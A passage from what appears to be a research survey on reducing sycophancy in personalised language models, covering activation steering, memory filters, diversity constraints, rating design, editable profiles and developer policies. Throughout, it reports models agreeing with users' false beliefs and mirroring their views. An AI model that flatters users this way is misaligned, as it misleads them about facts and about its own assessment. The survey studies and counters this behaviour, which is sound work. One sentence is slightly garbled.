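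Other researchers try to reduce agreement by changing the internal activations of the language model that writes the answers. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions containing a false belief, ran a model on an agreeing and a correcting answer to each, and averaged the difference in its activations. Subtracting this difference while the model writes should make it agree less. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a filter on its stored memories already in place, mild subtraction lowered sycophancy from 35.8% to 31.3%, but the change was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't check whether the model had become more disagreeable in general. They cite work by Buchan showing that subtracting such a difference can also suppress agreement with true statements.

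*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) raises a similar concern, that internal features found this way may track politeness or positivity rather than sycophancy. To check this, it compares the features with random ones on seven characteristics of sycophancy. But those characteristics include politeness and positive sentiment, so a strong overall correlation would not show whether the features track sycophancy or just those two.

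### Withholding the profile

A system can also keep a user's profile but leave it out of the context when a question calls for a neutral answer. *PersistBench* gives a usable criterion for identifying such questions, which is that the right answer should be factual and independent of the user's beliefs or attributes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest excluding profiles from tasks that call for correction, but did not test this approach.

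A question may need only part of a user's profile, so sorting questions into those that use the profile and those that don't is too crude. For example, a system might have stored that a user is vegetarian and that she believes spinach supplies all the iron she needs. If she asks whether to take an iron supplement, knowing her diet is useful, but her belief about spinach could bias the answer.

Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues built a filter that makes this distinction. A language model labels each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and the question as objective or personal. A fixed table then determines whether the system keeps the memory, drops it or rewrites it with a warning that it is a belief, not an established fact. If the label is unclear, the system keeps the memory.

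They tested the filter on four small open models with MemSyco-Bench, and compared it with removing every memory, adding the warnings to every memory, and instructing the model in one sentence not to let preferences override evidence. Three language models judged the answers. Removing every memory reduced sycophancy most, but on Llama 3.1 8B its average accuracy was 13.5%, compared with 44.0% for the filter. Part of that gap comes from the benchmark's design, since many of its questions can't be answered correctly without the memory, so the 13.5% isn't an estimate of how accurate a chatbot without a profile would be in general.

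The filter lowered sycophancy on factual questions in all four models, significantly so in 11 of 12 combinations of model and judge. The filter was much less effective when a memory contradicted objective evidence. Without any defence, three of the models followed the memory in 96% to 100% of these cases, and with the filter they still did so in at least 80%. Llama followed the memory in 31% to 48% of cases with the one-sentence instruction, depending on the judge, compared with 70% to 92% with the filter or a warning on every memory. The filter wasn't reliably better than these blanket warnings, either. A developer should therefore try the one-sentence instruction before building a classifier.

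Hu and colleagues tested five other methods with two models and four memory systems. The methods either condense the retrieved memories or ask the model to assess them first. With GPT-4o-mini, the most effective methods improved the score for avoiding over-personalisation by up to 20%, but often lowered the score on a separate test of using memories correctly, by up to 8.5%. The methods that did not change the second score improved the first by at most 6.7%. Every combination still scored well below the same model without memory.

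The analysis also shows why better search won't solve the problem. Memory systems retrieved notes even for unrelated questions, which a stricter similarity threshold could prevent. But when questions were designed to resemble the user's interests without being about them, the misleading notes were close in meaning to the question. The note that a user supports a higher minimum wage is likewise risky when the user asks about rent control, because it is relevant to the question.

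### Requiring a range of views

Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization with explicit diversity constraints". The idea is to satisfy the user's preferences as far as possible while keeping the range of views above a minimum. In the notation used so far, with d(x, y) as a score for how well an answer covers the serious positions on a question, this becomes

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[r(x,y,u)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[d(x,y)]\ge c.$$

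The solution has the same form as before, with the reward changed to r + b·d, where b is a bonus just large enough to meet the minimum c. Suppose a user's reward for a one-sided answer is 1.39 higher than for one that covers both sides, and the starting model writes each kind half the time. At β = 0.5, the user gets a two-sided answer 6% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a bonus of 2.08, or 2.89 for a user whose gap is 2.20. The users who most dislike two-sided answers therefore need the largest bonus, and a single bonus for everybody would leave them below the minimum.

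These users are worse off by their own ratings. The first user's average reward falls from about 1.30 to 0.28. This drop could be a loss or a benefit, depending on whether their ratings match what they would want after careful thought.

Scoring the range of views is harder than the algebra. A score that counts opposing arguments would encourage a model to present two sides of a question that has one correct answer, so the constraint must exclude settled facts, and somebody has to decide which facts are settled. A model could also satisfy the score by adding a token sentence at the end. Even a balanced answer may not change anybody's mind, since the field experiments on Twitter found little benefit from showing people the other side.

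Gârbacea doesn't test the proposal, but she points out that training one model for everybody also risks narrowing the range of views. She cites a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Requiring balance in every answer might strengthen this effect if people copy the neutrality instead of using the arguments to reach a view.

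### Asking for better ratings

The remedies so far use the ratings as they are, but a designer could also change what the ratings measure. For example, users could score accuracy and agreement separately, although users who are wrong would mistake one for the other, as in the minimum-wage example.

It is more informative to include questions on which the designer already knows the answer. When the user is right, the agreeing answer is also the accurate one, so its advantage is the sum of the two weights. When the user is wrong, its advantage is the agreement weight minus the accuracy weight. Suppose a user picks the agreeing answer 90% of the time when right and 30% of the time when wrong. Then

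$$w_{\text{agree}}+w_{\text{acc}}=\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.1}=2.20,\qquad w_{\text{agree}}-w_{\text{acc}}=\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.7}=-0.85,$$

which gives 0.67 for agreement and 1.52 for accuracy. This user mostly values accuracy, though they have some liking for agreement that the system can now remove. Comparisons in which the user was always right could not have separated the two.

This method requires users to rate questions they didn't ask, and estimates from five comparisons of each kind would be very rough. It also doesn't help with contested moral questions, where nobody can supply the correct answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a related fix for pooled data, in which developers check how often users' claims are valid and reweight the comparisons so that the model doesn't learn to always agree from examples where the user was right. They don't train a model on the reweighted data.

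A system could also ask users to rate an answer again later. Someone who liked being told that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault may judge that advice differently if the other person hasn't spoken to them for a month. OpenAI relied on the same idea in 2025 when it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But a delayed rating helps only if something has happened in the meantime to show whether the advice was good. A user who still holds a mistaken belief about the minimum wage a month later will give the same thumbs-up to an answer that supports it, and may also have forgotten what the answer said. Users rarely rate an answer even once, so asking again would also yield very little data unless the system did so only for important advice.

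### Letting users see and edit the profile

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) combines ratings with the kind of direct control that PRISM's returning participants preferred. Its system first has a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. After each choice, the system shows the user in words what it would infer. The user can then confirm or remove each inference, or change it on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

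These corrections set a target, θ̄, for the user's weights θ, which the system fits by minimising

$$-\log P(\text{choices}\mid\theta)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2.$$

The middle part is PReF's penalty, and the last part pulls the weights towards what the user said about themselves.

In preregistered experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, weights fitted to the named dimensions predicted new choices better than weights fitted to random dimensions. Users' corrections could improve the predictions further, and they consistently made people more likely to endorse the result. Among the remedies, this is the best evidence that involves real users correcting what a system had inferred from their choices. But the participants did not rate chatbot answers, and the dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between those,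 compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Unnamed qualities, such as agreement with the user, could therefore still explain much of the variation between chatbot answers.

An edit also has less effect than it appears to if the system treats it as one more piece of evidence. Suppose the user who chose agreement eight times in ten is shthe statement "prefers answers that agree with them" and removes it, which sets the target to zero. With λ = 1, the weight without the correction is 0.90, and a model trained at β = 1 agrees 71% of the time. With μ = 1, the correction lowers the weight to 0.68 and the rate to 66%. Even with μ = 10, the model still agrees 56% of the time. A user who deletes a statement probably expects it to have no effect, which requires the system to set the weight to zero.

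Letting users edit their profiles fixes mistakes about them, but an accurate profile can still lead to a filter bubble. A user may read the entry "likes answers that support a higher minimum wage", find it accurate and keep it.

*Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* (Tolety, Mika and colleagues) suggests a different control, which would let users turn personalisation up or down or ask for contrasting views beside a personalised answer. The paper notes that the choice of default setting then becomes important, presumably because many people will never change it. It presents the control as a direction for research and reports no experiment.

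### Who should set the limits

All of these remedies require someone to decide what a user's preferences may not change. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within Bounds*, argue that society should set the outer limits. They propose three tiers: restrictions that apply to every model, further rules that each provider chooses, and the user's preferences within those limits.

Gârbacea puts more weight on the individual. She argues that pooled training already imposes the majority's norms on everyone else, so refusing to personalise is not neutral. She would let users choose behaviour that mainly affects them, such as tone, but keep behaviour that affects others the same for everyone. She wants public deliberation to decide which behaviour users can choose, with procedures for contesting those decisions, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values.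 Her position is fairly close to that of Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, and differs mostly in how much it leaves to the user.

Tolety and colleagues attribute the problem to current training methods, which reward a model for satisfying its user, whether its answer suits the person or only flatters them. They want training to reward well-founded dissent and penalise excessive agreement. Their claim that maximising personalisation with today's methods will "almost inevitably" produce sycophancy goes further than the evidence. PRISM-X, for example, couldn't attribute its models' sycophancy to tailoring them to individual users.

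They also raise a harder question, whether it is sycophantic for a model to agree with a user's harmless opinion when no answer is correct. If it isn't, personalisation may need no limits on matters of taste and some matters of value. Viewpoint mirroring suggests a partial answer. If a model tells two users with opposite views that each has the stronger argument, it misleads at least one of them about its assessment, even if neither view is provably wrong.

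#### Whether limits are paternalistic

Adults are free to read a partisan newspaper or choose friends who share their politics. If someone wants a chatbot that shares their outlook, a company that insists on balance is replacing their judgement with its own. The company may also be biased about which views count as serious.

One reply is that the restriction applies only to what the system infers, so a user can still ask for the best case for a higher minimum wage and get it. The system just can't conclude from a few thumbs-up that the user never wants to hear the other side. Gârbacea adds that people have preferences about their preferences, and that many don't want to be in a filter bubble. In her view, autonomy also includes being able to revise one's values, which is harder for someone who never encounters alternatives.

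Her appeal to harm is less convincing. She counts factual accuracy among the behaviours that affect others, but a false belief about one's own diet may hurt nobody else. A better reason not to personalise facts is that people who ask factual questions normally want the true answer, so giving it respects their choice. That argument doesn't extend to compulsory balance on questions of value, where the objection is strongest. A balanced default that users can deliberately switch off would answer most of that objection.

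Tolety and colleagues disagree with people who would leave the matter to the market, expecting users to notice flattery and go elsewhere. They reply that social media users did not escape echo chambers this way, and that employees often can't choose which model they use. The evidence described earlier supports their first point, since people didn't notice a chatbot's slant towards their own side and OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic update.

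#### What developers have written down

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, include a rule against sycophancy. Under this rule, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The model may acknowledge why someone holds a view, but should not change its position just to agree with them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also rules out sycophancy and makes balanced information on contested questions the default. Users can still change the style of the answers, for instance by asking for blunt feedback.

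Both companies make roughly the distinction described at the start of this section between style, which can be personalised, and facts, which should not be. The documents describe what the companies intend, but the tests with stored memories showed that their models don't always behave as intended.
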